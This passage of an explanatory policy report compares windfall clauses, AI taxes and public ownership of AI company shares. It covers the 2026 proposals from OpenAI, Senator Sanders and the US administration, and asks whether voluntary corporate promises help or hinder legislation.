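A tax reduces the risk less when the race is between companies in different countries. If each government taxes half of its own company's prize, the effect is like that of a clause with a separate fund for each developer, and the risk falls only to 20.6%. If only one of the two governments has the tax, the risk is 21.7%. A clause with a single distributor for both companies would lower it to 13.2%. The clause therefore has its clearest advantage over a tax in an international race, but that is also where it would be hardest to get every developer to sign and to enforce the contract against the winner.

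### When a tax could replace the clause

O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend letting an appropriate tax replace the clause, so that a signatory does not pay twice on the same profits. They would count a well-designed global tax that most people regarded as legitimate as appropriate, but not a poorly designed national one.

They doubt that anyone could write this distinction into the contract in advance. The signatory would instead petition an independent global body with legal and ethical expertise, which would decide whether the tax should replace all or part of the payment owed under the clause. Suppose a company owed $488 billion under the clause and $300 billion under a new global tax. If the body accepted the tax as a partial replacement, the company would owe the distributor the remaining $188 billion. If the $300 billion were a national tax that the body rejected, the company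 would owe both amounts, a total of $788 billion, or about 16% of its $5 trillion profit.

The contract should also suspend payments only while the tax is in force. If the tax cancelled the clause permanently and a later government repealed the tax, the public would lose both sources of money.

The choice of judges would matter a lot, because judging whether a tax is good is partly political. A tax that an elected parliament passed to help its own country's unemployed workers might fail the test because it isn't global. Many people would find it strange if, under a private contract, the parliament's decision counted as less legitimate than one made by the contract's own distributor.

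### A public fund that owns shares

A public fund would collect shares instead of a yearly payment. The "Sovereign Automation Fund" that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss would pay out the dividends on its shares and give the public votes in AI companies. It would start at once, so companies would get used to public owners before the sums became enormous. Under a windfall clause, by contrast, a company might resist more strongly as the first big payment approached. But giving up a stake immediately costs a company more than accepting a distant and unlikely obligation, so fewer companies would volunteer for the fund.

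O'Keefe and colleagues also expected competition authorities to look closely at a single owner with large stakes in rival companies. They thought a government that took shares instead of buying them would provoke intense opposition, and that American courts might require it to compensate the owners.

The American proposals of 2026 are very different in size and detail.

| Proposal | What companies would give | Who would hold the shares | Last reported position |
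| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Left for public debate | A fund that pays its returns to citizens | An idea for discussion since April |
| OpenAI's government stake | 5% of OpenAI, with similar stakes from other developers | Undecided, perhaps accounts for American households | Very preliminary talks in July |
| Sanders's bill | Enough new shares to give the public half of each company | A fund under a seven-member commission | In a Senate committee since 18 June |
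| The administration's ideas | Undecided | Children's investment accounts or a wealth fund | No decision in June |

OpenAI proposed its fund in a 13-page policy paper. The company called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduced the paper. The fund would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in "AI-driven economic growth". According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips, that growth would come from companies in general, not just OpenAI. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company announced that it had since awarded grants to 14 independent projects on related questions. The paper commits OpenAI to much less than a windfall clause would, because it gives nobody a right to any of the company's money.

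The 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $120 for each American, based on the $850 billion valuation in Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part.

### What Sanders's bill would require

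Sanders would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI services, computing infrastructure, data centres or advanced robotics, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). A company could therefore owe half its shares while making a loss, whereas a signatory to the 2020 clause would owe nothing until its profits reached about $126 billion.

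The American Action Forum, a policy group that criticises the bill, points out that the shares have to be new. For the public to own half of a company with 100 shares, the company would have to create another 100, because creating only 50 would give the public a third. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would be a claim on half as much of the company.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* also taxes shares that a company issues later, including those it gives to staff. This would protect the public's stake from the gradual dilution that affects the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund. It would also make raising money much more expensive, because a company that sold investors $10 billion of new shares would have to give the fund another $10 billion worth to keep the public's stake at 50%. Analysts quoted by The Center Square predicted that the bill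 would put American companies at a disadvantage and push development abroad.

Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations, and would not owe the tax until they did. Google or Microsoft might then have a reason to delay, unless the government could force them to hurry.

Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That would take about $350 billion in cash a year. But many AI companies spend their profits instead of paying dividends, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he didn't expect normal dividends "for a very long time". Without dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to pay people. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50%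 to about 30% in ten years, and it would lose the votes attached to the shares it sold.

Sanders also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fall would still shrink the fund and the payments that people might by then depend on.

The fund's votes would probably do more for safety than its money. A share in the whole company takes the same fraction of its existing business as of its future windfall. In the earlier example of two companies with $1 trillion businesses racing for another $1 trillion, taking half of everything would leave a selfish company's incentives unchanged and the risk of disaster at 22.9%, while a charge on only the new $1 trillion would lower the risk to 15.7%. But the commission that ran the fund could use its votes in every American developer to demand more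 testing or a slower pace, which neither a tax nor a windfall clause could do. The President would nominate the commission's seven members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so the commission's willingness to slow the race would depend on who held power in Washington.

### Would the government be a cautious owner?

A government that owns shares in AI companies profits when those companies do well. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that this would give the government a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The concern was more pressing because OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake became public days after Washington had delayed one of the company's models.

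The federal government already has some of this conflict, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. A 5% stake would add fairly little to that. But share prices react within minutes to news of a delayed release, and voters with AI shares in their own accounts would notice the loss. Under Sanders's plan, the public's fund would bear half of any fall in value.

Public ownership of shares would not make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Fortune (2026) pointed out that policymakers would also have to agree on how to invest and how to use any income. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist unrelated to Senator Bernie Sanders, and the security expert Bruce Schneier prefer "public AI", in which public institutions build AI systems. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026), they give the example of Apertus, which they consider far more transparent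 than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but not a serious competitor in performance. Public AI could substantially reduce private windfalls by keeping prices down, but only if it were a strong competitor.

### Where the proposals stand

According to Roll Call (2026), Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

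The administration seemed more open to smaller stakes. In June 2026 Trump said a public share in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing", and Axios reported that supporters in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a wealth fund. The talks were at an early stage, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly.

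The government also lacked an obvious way to get the shares. It had acquired part of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, but AI developers are worth so much more that a meaningful stake would be very expensive. A compulsory transfer would need approval from a sceptical Congress. The U.S. Treasury does now accept large voluntary donations of publicly traded shares for Trump Accounts. Anthropic could make one now that its shares trade publicly, but the money would reach only American children.

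### Do voluntary promises delay legislation?

O'Keefe and colleagues thought a windfall clause might make new rules for an AI monopoly seem less necessary, because the public would already be sharing the profits. Or it might instead make them easier to pass, because a company that had given away part of its fortune would have less to spend on lobbying. They also took seriously the danger that a generous promise would give a company political cover for behaving badly elsewhere, but they did not think this outweighed the clause's benefits.

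Parts of the 2026 debate suggest that company proposals helped advance legislation. Fortune reported that Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill, and OpenAI published its own fund proposal two months before the announcement. Sanders asked for ten times the share that OpenAI later offered, but he cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's ideas in support of his plan in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* also refers readers to an Anthropic paper on economic policy. Public ownership was harder to dismiss as a fringe idea once the companies themselves had supported a version of it.

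But the same offer could weaken Sanders's bill. After Sanders announced the bill, Altman met him and said that he too wanted the public to own part of AI companies, but couldn't support a 50% stake (Fortune, June 2026). A politician who wants to do something about AI wealth without fighting the industry can now support a 5% stake instead. Critics had already described OpenAI's April ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism", Fortune reported at the time. One AI lobbyist told Semafor that even the companies that had praised public stakes were unlikely to seriously pursue them.

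Campaigners were still calling for a tax when Anthropic went public, a month after its October promise of 5% of its shares. This is only modest evidence that voluntary promises don't weaken support for a tax, because committed campaigners are the people least likely to be satisfied by a voluntary gift. A legislator dropping a tax because of a company's promise would be much stronger evidence that promises do weaken support, but there is no clear example so far. Public hostility to AI may also have encouraged both the promises and the bills, in which case neither caused the other.

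A promise can include support for legislation. More than 1,000 people have signed The AI Pledge for Humanity, which commits them to share some of their earnings from AI and to campaign for a universal basic income. The pledge sets no amount and has no means of enforcement. A windfall clause could go further by forbidding the signatory to lobby against a global tax that met agreed standards.

The replacement rule would already give signatories a reason to welcome such a tax. In the example above, the $300 billion global tax would cost a signatory nothing extra, because its payment to the distributor would fall by the same amount, while a rival that did not sign would pay the full $300 billion. But if a national tax did not count towards the clause, a signatory would pay both, and so would have more reason than its rivals to lobby against the tax.
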